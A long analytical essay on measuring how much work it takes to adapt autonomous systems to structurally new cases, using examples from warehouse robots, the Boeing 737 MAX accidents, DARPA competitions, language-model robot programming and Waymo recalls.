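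Anyone can rewrite the description so that a structural change becomes a change of values. If the description includes softness and transparency, with transparency running from 0 for cardboard to 1 for clear plastic, the bag is just a box with new values for both. If it includes the number of people handling the box, the handover changes a 0 to a 1. If the goal already includes a penalty w for each breakage, the order to protect fragile goods just raises w. A description that gave the position of every particle in the warehouse would turn any event into a change of values. On this view, the line between parametric and structural changes depends only on how somebody chose to write the description, not on anything in the robot or the warehouse.

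Researchers who classify novelty have had the same difficulty. SAIL-ON, a DARPA programme on AI systems that adapt to novel situations, produced a hierarchy of novelty with levels for objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, environments, goals and events. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) applies the hierarchy and reports that some changes fit more than one level, so it assigns each to the level that fits best. Molineaux and colleagues provide formal tests for the levels but concede that their language allows the same change to be described in different ways, which leaves some "wiggle room".

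The objection is right that no description is the natural one, but the turnaround test measures developers' work, and the developers worked from one particular description. A team that never considered transparency has no sensor, training data or routine for it, so the robot still can't find the bag if an outsider later adds transparency to the list.

If the developers then give the robot a fragile-goods setting, the next fragile order is a parametric variation, so the description has to grow after each adaptation. The drawback of adding settings, according to Woods's 2015 slides, is that designers promise "generic flexibility" but users get an explosion of features, options and modes, with new types of error.

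### Does it help to fix the description in advance?

The natural remedy is to accept only a description that both sides signed before the demonstration. This works if neither side can write the description to suit itself.

A developer might pad the list with transparency, dampness, people and fifty other factors, then claim that every new case is only parametric. Padding gains the developer much less if a factor counts as listed only when the demonstration varied it, and only over the range the demonstration covered. If every box was cardboard, a clear bag introduces a new factor, even if "transparency" is on the signed list. Padding the list then requires more trials. Ten factors at three levels each take 21 trials to vary one at a time, and 59,049 to try in every combination. Most developers will run closer to 21, so an assessor should also spot-check a few combinations, such as the heaviest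 box in the dimmest permitted light.

The opposite trick is to leave an obvious factor off the list. If the list omits mass, every heavier box counts as a new factor, and a developer who handles one in an afternoon seems to have achieved a lot. The buyer should be able to add factors to the list before signing.

An honest description can still be too coarse. Lohn covered about the same share of a photograph with one large patch or many small ones, and all five networks performed worse with the small patches. If a description listed only the share of the image covered, moving from the large patch to the small ones wouldn't count as a change. An assessor who discovers such an omission after the signing should record the missing factor, in this case the number of patches, as new, because the developers hadn't allowed for it.

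Two robots with different demonstrations will also have different descriptions. *NovelGym* (2024), another simulated test world, gives the example of a flipped layout, which is new to an agent that navigates by assuming a particular layout but may not be new to one that uses LiDAR, a laser distance sensor. According to *NovPhy* (2023), a set of physical-reasoning tests, the SAIL-ON programme also defined novelty relative to the agent, as situations that violate the explicit or implicit assumptions in the agent's model of the world. Molineaux and colleagues object that relative definitions rule out fair comparisons, because two agents face the "same" novelty only if they have had identical experiences.

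A buyer comparing two robots can avoid this problem by giving both the same next case and using one shared description to judge how new it is. If one robot needs few hours because it has handled clear bags before, that is a real advantage and should count.

### Systems whose developers cannot list the factors

The makers of a pre-trained robot model can describe what they demonstrated, but they often can't say what was in its training data. The data may have included thousands of clear bags, or none. The signed description still shows what the demonstration varied, but it no longer shows which cases training had prepared the system for.

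One substitute for a list is a distance. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) calls a state of the world v novel for an agent if it is far enough from everything in the agent's experience E:

the smallest D(w, v), over all w in E, is greater than δ,

where D measures dissimilarity and δ is a threshold. The same framework allows for novelty without any new object, as when familiar things start to turn up in different proportions. With brightness, the distance is easy to define. With a bag and a box, somebody has to decide how much softness counts against how much transparency, and the dispute over descriptions returns as a dispute over D. Lohn suggests that assessors may have to settle for rough grades, running from "in-distribution" to "very far" out of it.

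*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from what the system did when it succeeded. It studies software agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a terminal, where the conditions that matter are hard to list in advance. Its method, AGNI, uses a language model to find conditions that successful runs relied on but that were not in the instructions, such as permission to write to a certain folder. AGNI then breaks one of these conditions, for instance by making the folder read-only, and leaves the task and the pass mark unchanged. An assessor could do something similar with the warehouse robot. If recordings of its successful lifts suggest that it always located a box by its straight edges, a sack would be a good next case.

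For these systems, "structural" effectively means that a case breaks something the successful runs depended on. That is often enough for choosing a case, but it doesn't establish that the system was unprepared, since training may have given it another method that the recorded runs never needed. Scoring the unchanged system on the new case will show whether it has one.

### Choosing a fair next case

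Cases that outsiders draw from real sites and seal in advance can still be too easy or too remote. AGNI, by Singh and colleagues, filters for both problems. It keeps a changed task only if the original solution fails, a revised one passes, and a capable model solves the task at least once. It discards tasks that the model passed by exploiting a loophole. It also uses a language model to rate how plausible each change would be in real use, and selects tasks of varied difficulty.

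For the robot, an assessor can check that a case is not too easy by confirming that a plain routine written for the demonstrated boxes fails on it. The competing robots are unsuitable for this check. If system B already handles clear bags without adaptation, rejecting bags as too easy would remove B's best result, a turnaround of zero hours.

A person could check that a case is possible by steering the same arm by remote control. If a skilled operator can stack the bags, the hardware is good enough. But this filter limits the test. Singh and colleagues point out that the ability of their solving model caps the difficulty of the tasks they keep, and the remote-control check would likewise screen out every case that needs a new gripper. If the buyer receives goods that need one, these cases belong in the test, and buying and fitting the gripper count as turnaround work.

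How far a test case can reasonably depart from the robot's current work depends mostly on the buyer's business. A warehouse buyer would learn nothing useful from a year spent teaching a stacking robot to drive a lorry, but returned clothes in clear bags are a fair request if they arrive every week. The assessor can take order records from the sites where the robot might go next and draw one case that adds a factor, one that adds a relation and one that changes the goal. Drawing three cases at random from all the records would usually waste the effort, because if 95 jobs in 100 are ordinary boxes, all three will be ordinary boxes about 86% of the time.

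## Whether the work of adaptation measures brittleness

An assessor who has chosen fair cases and recorded the hours still needs a reason to treat those hours as a sign of brittleness. Woods's question implies a reason, which the four steps below reconstruct. The wording and order of the steps are not his.

1. Under idealised conditions, developers can show almost any system succeeding.
2. Success under such conditions therefore can't separate a system with general competence from one that people fitted to the case by hand.
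3. When the next case is structurally new, people have to do the fitting again.
4. The work they do again therefore reveals how much of the original success was fitting.

Fitting by hand means making choices that suit one case and little else, such as tuning the warehouse robot's grip to one brand of cardboard. A robot that succeeds mostly because of such choices should be brittle, failing abruptly when they stop being right. The weakest step in the argument is inferring hand-fitting from the hours of work, because adaptation can take many hours for other reasons.

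### How much a demonstration rules out

A successful demonstration shows that a system can do the task under at least some conditions. A robot whose fingers can't hold cloth will fail a towel-folding demonstration however the lamps and tables are arranged. The claim that developers can demonstrate almost anything, which comes from the first half of Doyle's catch, is therefore too strong if taken literally.

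The argument needs only a weaker claim, that a broadly competent system and a narrowly fitted one would both perform well in front of an audience. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), by Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, including Woods, gives a reason to expect this. It argues that even the simplest machine can seem autonomous if people constrain its task and surroundings enough. A thermostat can control the temperature of a living room by itself for years, although nobody designed it to work outdoors in Antarctica. Someone who saw it only in the living room couldn't tell how narrow its range was.

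### What an unscripted trial adds

Developers don't stage every success. Some run their machines in places they haven't prepared, and a success there is much better evidence of general competence. Bayes' rule shows how much better:

odds after a success = odds before × (chance that a competent system passes ÷ chance that a fitted system passes).

Suppose a buyer thinks a robot is equally likely to be competent or fitted. In a staged demonstration, a competent robot might pass 99% of the time and a fitted one 95%. The ratio of these chances is 1.04, so a success raises the buyer's confidence that the robot is competent from 50% to about 51%. In an unscripted trial, the chances might be 90% and 30%, and one success would raise that confidence from 50% to 75%. These numbers are invented, but the ratio will be close to 1 whenever the developers control the conditions.

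Five successes in independent, unscripted trials would raise the buyer's confidence above 99%. But if all five trials take place in the same warehouse, the later successes add little evidence, because a robot fitted to that warehouse would achieve them too.

So success can separate competence from fitting if the trial is hard enough for a fitted system, and the premise that it can't holds only for staged demonstrations. The turnaround test is still useful. It begins by running the unchanged system on a new case, which is itself an unscripted trial. If the robot passes, the buyer has learned most of what there is to learn. If it fails, the buyer can still use the hours of repair to tell whether the robot needs a small adjustment or a new design.

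### Software that redoes the fitting

A newer objection to the premise that people must redo the fitting is that software can increasingly do it for them. *AURORA* (2025) describes language-model agents that build a simplified mathematical model of a physical system, design a controller based on that model, monitor the controller and revise it when performance degrades. On five of its test systems, which include models of a CD player, a building and parts of the International Space Station, the first design took 10 to 28 minutes and each later cycle of adaptation took 3 to 8 minutes.

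The adaptation takes almost no person-hours. But on each of the five systems, one adaptation cycle took 29% to 33% as long as the first design, so the agents repeated a good part of the work. The comparison is rough, because a system may need several cycles and a controller that has drifted is a milder problem than a structurally new case.

*AURORA* also reports tests with parts of its method removed. Normally the agents use a diagnosis to choose which part to repair. When they instead retrained everything after any sign of trouble, convergence took roughly twice as long and the average tracking error rose from 6.52% to 7.20%. Without repeated rounds of correction, none of the five attempts on a seven-jointed robot arm produced a stable controller. How quickly a system adapts therefore depends partly on how well a person or program can locate the fault.

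The premise survives if "people" includes the software they use, and if the log counts computing as well as person-hours.

### A narrow system kept to its purpose

A system doesn't need refitting if it never gets a new case. Suppose the warehouse puts its robot behind a fence, feeds it one kind of box and installs a scale that diverts anything over 10 kg. Adapting this robot to handle transparent bags might take a year, but that wouldn't matter to the warehouse because the robot never receives them.

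Safety engineers build narrow systems on purpose. Koopman (2018), in slides for a NASA workshop, recommends specifying safe and unsafe regions of operation and triggering a safety response when needed. He advises engineers to simplify the safe region by drawing it smaller than it really is. In one of his examples, an 8.5-tonne robotic vehicle built for speeds up to 80 km/h has a safety-critical function that enforces a speed limit. Engineers can check a limit like this with traditional software methods even if they can't validate the machine learning elsewhere in the vehicle.

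A high turnaround figure is a poor reason to withhold approval from such systems, but it does indicate how much depends on the fence and the scale. Those barriers can fail, and by Woods's law of stretched systems a manager will eventually want to raise the 10 kg limit. A narrow function can also go badly wrong in its original job if it starts receiving false information.

### Hours that have other causes

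The last step of the argument is to treat repeated work as repeated fitting. Suppose two robots each need 400 hours of work to handle clear bags at a new site. On the first, engineers spend 350 hours rewriting the vision and grasping software. On the second, they spend 40 hours on software and 360 on a delivery of new grippers, a fire inspection and a works-council agreement. The totals are the same, although only the first robot's software was closely fitted to cardboard.

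An assessor can deal with much of this by reporting software, hardware and paperwork separately. Some hardware changes still reflect the robot's narrowness. A gripper that can hold only rigid boxes is designed for particular cases, just as code can be, so replacing it is part of the work that narrowness causes. A fire inspection that every machine in the building must pass has nothing to do with the robot's design, so the assessor should leave it out when comparing robots but keep it in the buyer's budget.

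Low turnaround figures can mislead too. *AutonomyLens* (2026) proposes a testing tool in which language models set up simulations of an autonomous system and interpret the results. In early interviews with its developers, practitioners estimated that automating this kind of work could cut validation effort by 50% to 80%. If they are right, and 200 of the 400 hours needed to adapt a robot to a new case go on validation, the total would fall to between 240 and 300 hours with no change to the robot. A more skilled team could produce a similar drop.

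Preparation for the test is another cause of low figures. Once developers know that buyers will judge them by the next case, they can work through the likely cases in advance. Suppose the outside panel draws three cases from a field with 20 likely ones, and the developer has quietly prepared for 15. The chance that all three are among the prepared cases is

(15 × 14 × 13) ÷ (20 × 19 × 18) ≈ 40%.

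Sealing the cases doesn't prevent this, because the developer only has to guess the field. The buyer may be no worse off, since a robot that can already do 15 of the 20 likely jobs is useful. But the developer has added those jobs to the envelope one at a time, so the near-zero hours they now require are no evidence of how much work a sixteenth would take. The panel can reduce the problem by including some plausible but uncommon cases and regularly replacing the field's list of cases.

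The amount of repeated work is therefore better treated as an upper limit on visible refitting than as a measure of it. Comparing two systems is more reliable than using either figure alone, provided the teams, tools and paperwork are similar.

### People and machines as one system

Woods would probably object to treating the skilled team as a distortion. In his view, people and machines form a joint system, and assessing the machine without the people makes little sense.

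*The Seven Deadly Myths* makes the fullest case for this. Two of the myths concern measurement. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that people talk of autonomy as a single quantity when it combines self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control. For this reason, the essay rejects numbered "levels of autonomy" as a basis for development plans. NASA gave its early Mars rovers less freedom than their abilities allowed because a mistake would have been so expensive, which the essay calls under-reliance. Over-trust is the opposite error, in which a machine has more freedom than its abilities justify.

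The other five myths are that autonomy is a component engineers can install, that "autonomous systems" really are autonomous, that full autonomy would end the need for collaboration, that machines simply replace or multiply human ability, and that full autonomy is possible and always desirable. To counter the first of these, the paper quotes the Defense Science Board's description of autonomy as "a capability of the larger system". It accepts, however, that some jobs in industrial manufacturing can sensibly aim for as little human involvement as possible.

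On this view, a low turnaround figure that reflects a good team is a correct result, because the team is part of what the buyer needs. But a system has more than one team. The engineers who adapt the robot between jobs work in the developer's office with simulators and time to think, while the workers who run it during a job can only stop it or phone for help. A low figure that depends on the engineers is no evidence that the night shift can handle a jam, and it stops being relevant to the buyer when the service contract ends.

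Woods and Nolan, in a talk to software engineers, go further and say that only people can detect, analyse and fix novel problems. *AURORA*'s agents diagnose and repair degraded controllers, so "only" now looks too strong, at least for problems that modest. They also present Woods' Theorem, which says that as a system becomes more complex, any single agent's model of it rapidly becomes less accurate. If so, even an excellent operator needs colleagues who know other parts of the system.

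A serious objection to relying on people in this way is that human supervisors tend to become complacent, rely too much on the machine or lose confidence in their own judgement. *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) describes this long-recognised tendency, which training doesn't remove. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares Airbus and Boeing designs and concludes that interfaces contribute to excessive reliance on automation even among pilots. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, gives the example of the US Army's highly automated Patriot air defence system, which shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq through a complex mix of human and machine failures.

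The joint-system view predicts such failures, so these cases count only against the assumption that adding a person to a machine makes the pair safe. Woods and Balkin (2017) hold that more autonomy requires more sophisticated coordination, and they list working at cross purposes and getting stuck in stale models among the risks. The assessor should therefore run the turnaround test with the crew the buyer will actually have, with its ordinary training and workload, and report the engineers' contribution separately.

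### Surprise during use

Brittleness is a collapse in performance during use, when engineers can't change the machine. The test's largest limit is that it measures only the work they do between uses, when the machine is off, and this limit remains even if every logged hour is refitting.

A more brittle system can take less work to adapt than a less brittle one. A laundry robot that jams on a fitted sheet might need only ten hours of engineering before it can fold one, while a robot that puts the sheet aside and carries on with the towels might need a year. The first robot is better by the turnaround figure but worse by Woods's own definition of brittleness. Measuring how performance collapses requires other methods, such as plotting performance against rising demand.

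*Algorithmic Robustness* (2023) distinguishes three kinds of system, which helps describe what a system can do without its engineers. An invariant system behaves the same way whatever changes, like a vehicle that drives identically in any lighting. A responsive system reacts appropriately to the change, for instance by trying each of a fixed set of strategies. An adaptive system changes itself, as a vehicle would if it learned from experience how windblown dust affects braking. Other things being equal, *Algorithmic Robustness* favors invariance because it requires no time to adapt.

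Time decides whether any repair helps. If T is the time needed to detect a problem, work out a response and carry it out, and H is the time until the harm becomes irreversible, the response is useful only when

T < H.

For a hospital that needs new laundry arrangements by next month, H is several weeks, so a system that engineers can adapt in ten hours is a good choice. For a robotaxi in a citywide power cut, H may be seconds. Even *AURORA*'s quickest adaptation took three minutes, half the length of one of the flights described below. A turnaround figure estimates T only for redesign by engineers, and it does not measure H.

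### Literal-minded machines

Even a machine with nothing like a mind can be literal-minded in Woods's sense, which means that it can't tell whether its model of the world is right. If someone puts a hot lamp next to a thermostat, the thermostat turns the heating off and the room gets cold. The thermostat has responded correctly to the temperature at its sensor, but that is no longer the temperature of the room.

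The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about machines of this kind in 1950. Woods turns the warning into what he calls "Norbert's contrast", in which people, unlike artificial agents, are sensitive to context and have a stake in the outcome. When people fail to correct the mismatch, developers can say that the automation did the right thing, although what it did was right for a different situation.

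A thermostat misled by a nearby lamp does little damage, because someone soon feels cold and moves the lamp. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024) identifies three properties that make the same failure dangerous. Automation is wrong when its model doesn't match the situation, strong when it has the authority to act by itself or override people, and silent when it gives them little feedback about what it is doing, why, or what it will do next. The paper adds that such automation is often difficult to direct, so people who understand the problem still can't easily stop it. Its main example is the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people.

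### The two 737 MAX accidents

The MAX had a new software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. If the aircraft's nose rose too far, MCAS was supposed to bring it down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail. It detected a high nose using an angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

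Dekker and Woods report that MCAS acted twice as strongly as the pilots' own control inputs and moved the stabiliser faster than they could counter with the electric trim switches. It could stop after ten seconds and start again five seconds later, for as long as the sensor reported a high angle. Before the first accident, neither the manuals nor the training described it by name. The alert that should have warned crews when the two sensors disagreed also did not work on about 80% of the MAX fleet.

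Dekker and Woods connect these choices to how Boeing defined the system's boundary. The company didn't treat MCAS as safety-related, so it didn't require a second sensor channel. Engineers also thought of MCAS as only the controller and its software, excluding the sensor, the alerts and the pilots. In 2015 a Boeing employee with certification duties asked whether a single faulty sensor could make MCAS respond wrongly, and the company's test pilots dismissed the concern.

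*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes what happened after a mechanic in Denpasar fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air MAX on 28 October 2018. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat recognised what was happening and told the two pilots to use a pair of cutout switches that removed electrical power from the stabiliser control. They landed safely.

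The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but not the use of the switches. The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots struggled against it amid confusing alerts. Thirteen minutes after take-off the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. Flight 610's captain had over 5,100 hours on 737s and the first officer more than 4,200, so inexperience does not adequately explain the crash.

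These two flights are about as close as accident history comes to a controlled comparison of joint systems. The aircraft, the software and the faulty sensor were the same, but only the first flight had a third pilot, who wasn't busy flying and made the right diagnosis. One pair of flights can't prove that he made the difference, but no other explanation seems as strong.

The night between the flights was also the only time people on the ground could have intervened, but they lacked the most important information. Time between uses helps only if people correctly identify what went wrong in the last one. Woods describes a similar missed chance at NASA. In July 2013, the crew of the International Space Station found between half a litre and a litre of water in an astronaut's helmet after a spacewalk. They and the ground team blamed a leaking drink bag and replaced it. The leak was in the spacesuit,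 and the astronaut nearly drowned on the next spacewalk.

By the time of the second accident, on 10 March 2019, pilots had a recommended procedure. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa with no known technical problems. Soon after take-off its left angle-of-attack sensor began to give false readings, and MCAS activated four times. The procedure called for the crew to switch off the electric trim and move the stabiliser with a hand wheel. According to Dekker and Woods, the aircraft was by then moving too fast for the crew to turn the wheel against the force of the air. Their remaining option was to restore electrical power, which also restored MCAS. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people aboard.

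*The Seven Deadly Myths* would call this over-trust. MCAS had wide freedom to act but, with only one sensor, very little ability to detect when it should. It was also a narrow function doing the one job Boeing designed it to do.

### What a turnaround figure would have revealed

Suppose an assessor had tested the MAX before it entered service, and an outside panel had chosen "one angle-of-attack sensor gives false readings" as the next case. This is a structural change because it alters the relation between the reading and the aircraft's real angle, which MCAS relied on without checking. It might not look like one, since every reading could lie within the sensor's normal range.

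The most valuable result would have come before any adaptation, from putting an ordinary crew in a simulator of the unmodified aircraft. Boeing had evidence of roughly this kind. In its report, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure discusses a Boeing test pilot's ten-second MCAS scenario, which the committee labels "catastrophic". A turnaround test would have helped mainly by requiring such a simulator run, and only if the panel had thought of the case.

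The hours spent on repair would have been less informative. Some analysts blame the accidents on a basic design fault that engineers could have avoided with standard methods, such as comparing several sensors. If the agreed standard had required only that MCAS ignore a false reading, the repair might have taken a tiny fraction of the effort of building an airliner, and a buyer would have seen a low turnaround figure for a fault that killed 346 people.

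Dekker and Woods think this view of the fault is too narrow, because it treats each accident as a separate engineering slip and leaves the next strong, silent system in place. They want crews to be able to see what the automation is doing and redirect it. A standard that required this would have added displays, alerts, manuals and simulator training to the work required, making the total much higher. That total would have depended more on the choice of standard than on anything in the software.

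A log of turnaround work records only what people did, so skipping necessary work improves the result unless the standard makes the omission visible. Boeing's plans for pilot training on the 737 MAX illustrate the problem. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that the US aviation regulator first certified in 1967, and the committee lists "Level B" training, which involves no simulator sessions, as a design objective. The turnaround from the previous 737, measured in training hours, was therefore meant to be small. Part of the reduction came from leaving MCAS out of the training. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* summarises the committee's finding that Boeing expected pilots who were unaware of the system to deal with its malfunctions.

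An assessor can make the brittleness visible by timing how long the pilots take, in the unmodified run, to notice the misbehaviour, identify its source and stop it. The sum of these times is the T that matters in flight, and H is the time the pilots have before the dive becomes unrecoverable. If T is longer than H, the aircraft is not ready to carry passengers, even if engineers could fix the fault in an afternoon.

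## What adaptation has cost in robots and self-driving cars

Published records of adaptation are less complete than the log an assessor would keep in a turnaround test. Competition organisers publish scores and time limits, robot researchers publish the number of trial runs and the computing they used, and Waymo's recall reports contain dates, but person-hours are rarely published. Each record covers only part of the turnaround work, and often leaves out what people did before anyone started counting.

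### DARPA's competitions

DARPA's contests resemble turnaround tests, but they measure the result achieved in a fixed time rather than the work needed to reach a fixed result.

In the 2007 Urban Challenge, driverless cars crossed a mock city. Popular Science reports that every team received a detailed GPS map of the city on the morning of the event. Making that map was work on the new case, even though the teams didn't do it. MIT's team chose not to use the map and relied on the car's sensors. Its car left the road at one point and finished fourth. This gives some idea of how much the map helped, but the cars differed in many other ways too.

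The Subterranean Challenge, in which teams of robots searched for objects underground, changed the setting between rounds. DARPA planned preliminary events in tunnels, an underground urban site and natural caves, about six months apart. Teams had roughly a year to prepare for the final in September 2021. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) analysed 16 missions by the team from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. That team tied for the top score in the final and came second on a tie-break.

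Only 12 of the missions were a controlled comparison. The other four were recordings from caves in Queensland, where the team held its own event after the official one was cancelled because of the pandemic. The robots and their operator found 16 of 44 objects in four one-hour runs there.

In each controlled mission, held at CSIRO's own test site in Brisbane, the robots had half an hour to find 16 objects. An operator could redirect or steer the robots in six missions, and the robots explored by themselves in the other six. The assisted robots found 90 of 96 objects and the unassisted robots found 81, excluding two that came in after time had run out. Operators steered a robot directly for about two minutes per mission, but the robots were following the operator's directions 70% of the time. Counting only direct steering would therefore miss most of the human contribution.

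The unassisted robots also had human help. A person confirmed each find before it counted toward the score, and staff had already placed the radio relays because the software could not plan where to put them. Both operators had experience from about 100 earlier runs. Each did the assisted run before the unassisted one, so the order may have affected the results.

On one course, an added obstacle left only a narrow gap. The robots in one unassisted run got stuck there, while the operator in the matching run got them past it. In another pair of runs on the same course, assisted and unassisted robots covered about the same ground, so the gap didn't always stop unassisted robots. A person's help mattered most when the course contained a difficult feature, which fits Woods's view, but this is one incident.

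The success rate was 36% in the caves and 84% or more at the Brisbane test site, a larger difference than the one between assisted and unassisted robots. The caves were probably harder and the software used there was older, so unfamiliarity can explain only part of the difference.

In RACER, DARPA's later off-road programme, the software's contribution is easier to separate from the hardware's because DARPA gave three research teams vehicles with the same sensors and computers, according to the security news site HSToday. At a trial in the Mojave Desert, the teams covered 246 miles in 24.6 hours, an average of 10 mph, and completed more than 55 runs with nobody on board. In the next phase, teams had to move their software to a much larger vehicle and reach twice the first phase's target speeds. The higher speeds are outside the tested range, while the new vehicle responds differently to every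 command. A log of the hours spent moving the software to that vehicle would be a better measure of its adaptability than the mileage.

### A general-purpose robot model on an unfamiliar arm

Developers usually adapt a general-purpose robot model to a new job by recording people as they steer the robot through it, then training the model further on those demonstrations. The number of demonstrations is easy to report but doesn't include much of the labour. If a task needed 200 one-minute demonstrations, and putting everything back took two minutes each time, collecting them would take ten hours, two-thirds of it spent on resetting.

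Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboAuto*, measured how one such model performs before any of this work. They tested Physical Intelligence's π0.5 on a WidowX robot arm, using a version further trained on DROID, a public collection of recordings from a different kind of arm. The model attempted three tasks 20 times each: sorting slippery ping-pong balls, stacking a bowl and a cup, and wiping a word off a board. It scored zero on all three, meaning it didn't complete even one stage of any task.

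These zeros are only the starting point for a turnaround figure. They don't show how many demonstrations on the new arm would have been enough, which might have been a few dozen or more than several thousand. The starting point was lower still for two-armed tasks, because the released DROID version controls only one arm, as does another version trained on simulated household tasks. Somebody would have had to train a new version before the model could attempt two-armed tasks.

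### RoboAuto and the shift from labour to computing

In RoboAuto, the system that Liu and colleagues compared with π0.5, software does most of the adaptation. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6 in most of the tests, writes a program to control the robot, runs it, analyzes the results and revises the program.

Earlier systems of this kind had their own form of hand-fitting. One, ASPIRE, picked up a mug by lowering the gripper to a fixed height, then used the same height for a different mug and missed. Liu and colleagues designed RoboAuto to prevent this by keeping general advice separate from measurements. Its knowledge base has entries for kinds of object, such as sliding drawers or mugs with a side handle. Each entry describes how to handle the object and what to measure, but contains no numbers. The first version of the knowledge base drew on one demonstration video for each task in LIBERO-90,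 a set of simulated household tasks. RoboAuto adds to the entries as it works and saves programs that succeed.

Before acting, RoboAuto uses cameras and image-recognition models to measure the objects in front of it. It then divides the job into stages and checks each one before starting the next. To put a coffee pot on a lit stove, for example, it confirms that the stove is on before moving the pot. When it can't identify the cause of a failure, it runs a small experiment, such as trying several grips, without repeating the whole task.

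Liu and colleagues limit the number of trial runs. A run is one execution of a program in one practice scene, and experiments count toward the same limit. The search stops when a program works in all 15 practice scenes or the limit is reached. The researchers then freeze the last program and score it on 50 or 100 scenes that the search never used.

| Test set | What it changes or demands | Trial runs allowed per task | RoboAuto | ASPIRE |
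|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-PRO | Objects in new places, or a new goal | 45 | 89.1% | 71.7% |
| LIBERO-PRO Long | Several steps that depend on each other | 55 | 73.4% | 30.8% |
| LIBERO-Plus | New camera angle or layout | 45 or 55 | 90.3% | 44.7% |
| Robosuite | Precise contact, and sometimes two arms | 45 | 90.6% | 81.0% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | New simulator and a two-armed robot | 11 | 91.5% | Not tested |

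The comparison with ASPIRE is fairest on LIBERO-PRO Long and LIBERO-Plus, where Liu and colleagues ran both systems with the same language model. The other ASPIRE scores come from its developers. The averages also don't show some complete failures. When the objects were moved, RoboAuto never put a bowl in the top drawer, while ASPIRE did so in 86% of scenes.

In one experiment, the researchers came close to measuring turnaround work directly by counting the trial runs needed before a program first reached 80% success on each of five tasks. RoboAuto reached that mark on all five tasks within 19 runs when it had the full knowledge base, on three tasks when it had a random half of the entries, and on only one, after 44 runs, when it had none. Building up general knowledge beforehand therefore reduced later work, as Woods's argument about preparation would predict. The experiment slightly exaggerates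 the effect, because RoboAuto without any entries also has no guidance on what to measure in the scene.

The researchers restored RoboAuto to the same starting state before each task. A turnaround test requires this kind of freeze, but it made every task a first new case. The results therefore don't show whether each new case would take less work than the last, as seemed to happen with system B.

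Of these tests, RoboTwin 2.0 comes closest to using a new robot body. Its four tasks use a two-armed robot with different grippers in a different simulator. With 11 trial runs per task, RoboAuto succeeded in 91.5% of scenes when it used knowledge from LIBERO, compared with 24.5% without it. Using that knowledge also took more computing. RoboAuto processed an average of 23.6 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per task with the knowledge base and 9.3 million without it.

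On the 16 tasks in LIBERO-PRO Long and LIBERO-Plus, RoboAuto used an average of 42.7 million tokens per task and ASPIRE used 307.5 million. At a hypothetical price of $2 per million tokens, RoboAuto's tokens would cost about $85 per task, which is less than two hours of an engineer's time at $50 an hour. Few engineers could write and debug a robot program for a new task in that time. If these results carry over to ordinary sites, the person-hours needed for a new task would fall sharply, but the total cost would fall by less.

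People still do some of the work. They wrote the software that connects RoboAuto to each simulator, and a new robot needs its own basic commands for moving and gripping. On a real robot, somebody must also put the objects back after every trial run and keep the arm safe. If a run and reset took five minutes, 45 runs would take that person almost four hours, and their time would cost more than the computing. Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation and say that RoboAuto works fully autonomously only in simulation.

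On the WidowX arm, where π0.5 scored zero, RoboAuto completed every stage of the ball and dish tasks and 96% of the stages of the board-wiping task. ASPIRE scored 30%, 4% and 0% on the same three tasks. RoboAuto's results are impressive for knowledge gained in simulation, but they cover three tasks that its developers chose and scored themselves.

Other companies' work can also lower the turnaround figure. Liu and colleagues repeated five tasks with a newer language model, Claude Opus 5. RoboAuto averaged 29.6% on those tasks with the older model and 77.6% with the new one. A simple write-run-revise loop using the new model, without RoboAuto's knowledge base, measurements or staged checks, also averaged 29.6%. On these five tasks, the new model in a simple loop therefore did as well as the old model with everything the researchers had built around it. Five tasks are too few for a general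 rule, and RoboAuto had done badly on several of them. But the turnaround figure for such a system depends on the version of the language model, so the frozen copy has to specify it.

### Waymo's recalls

The public can follow how Waymo's cars adapt to new conditions because the company must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, which publishes the reports. The reports are Waymo's own account of what went wrong. Waymo also owns all the affected cars, so a recall usually means a software update rather than a trip to a garage.

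NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) concerns 1,212 Waymo cars that could drive into chains, gates and similar barriers across a road. There had been 16 such collisions, none causing injury. Waymo was already working on the problem when NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024, and it had updated the whole fleet by the end of 2024. The recall came more than four months after the repair, so the date of a recall is a poor guide to how long a repair took. Waymo claims only that the update made such collisions much less likely.

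Waymo itself introduced the fault behind the next recall. Its cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then wrongly classified themselves as blocking it and drove on while its lights were still flashing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), there were no collisions, but Waymo knew of 12 citations. Rerunning old cases after every change can catch this kind of fault if those cases include a stopped school bus.

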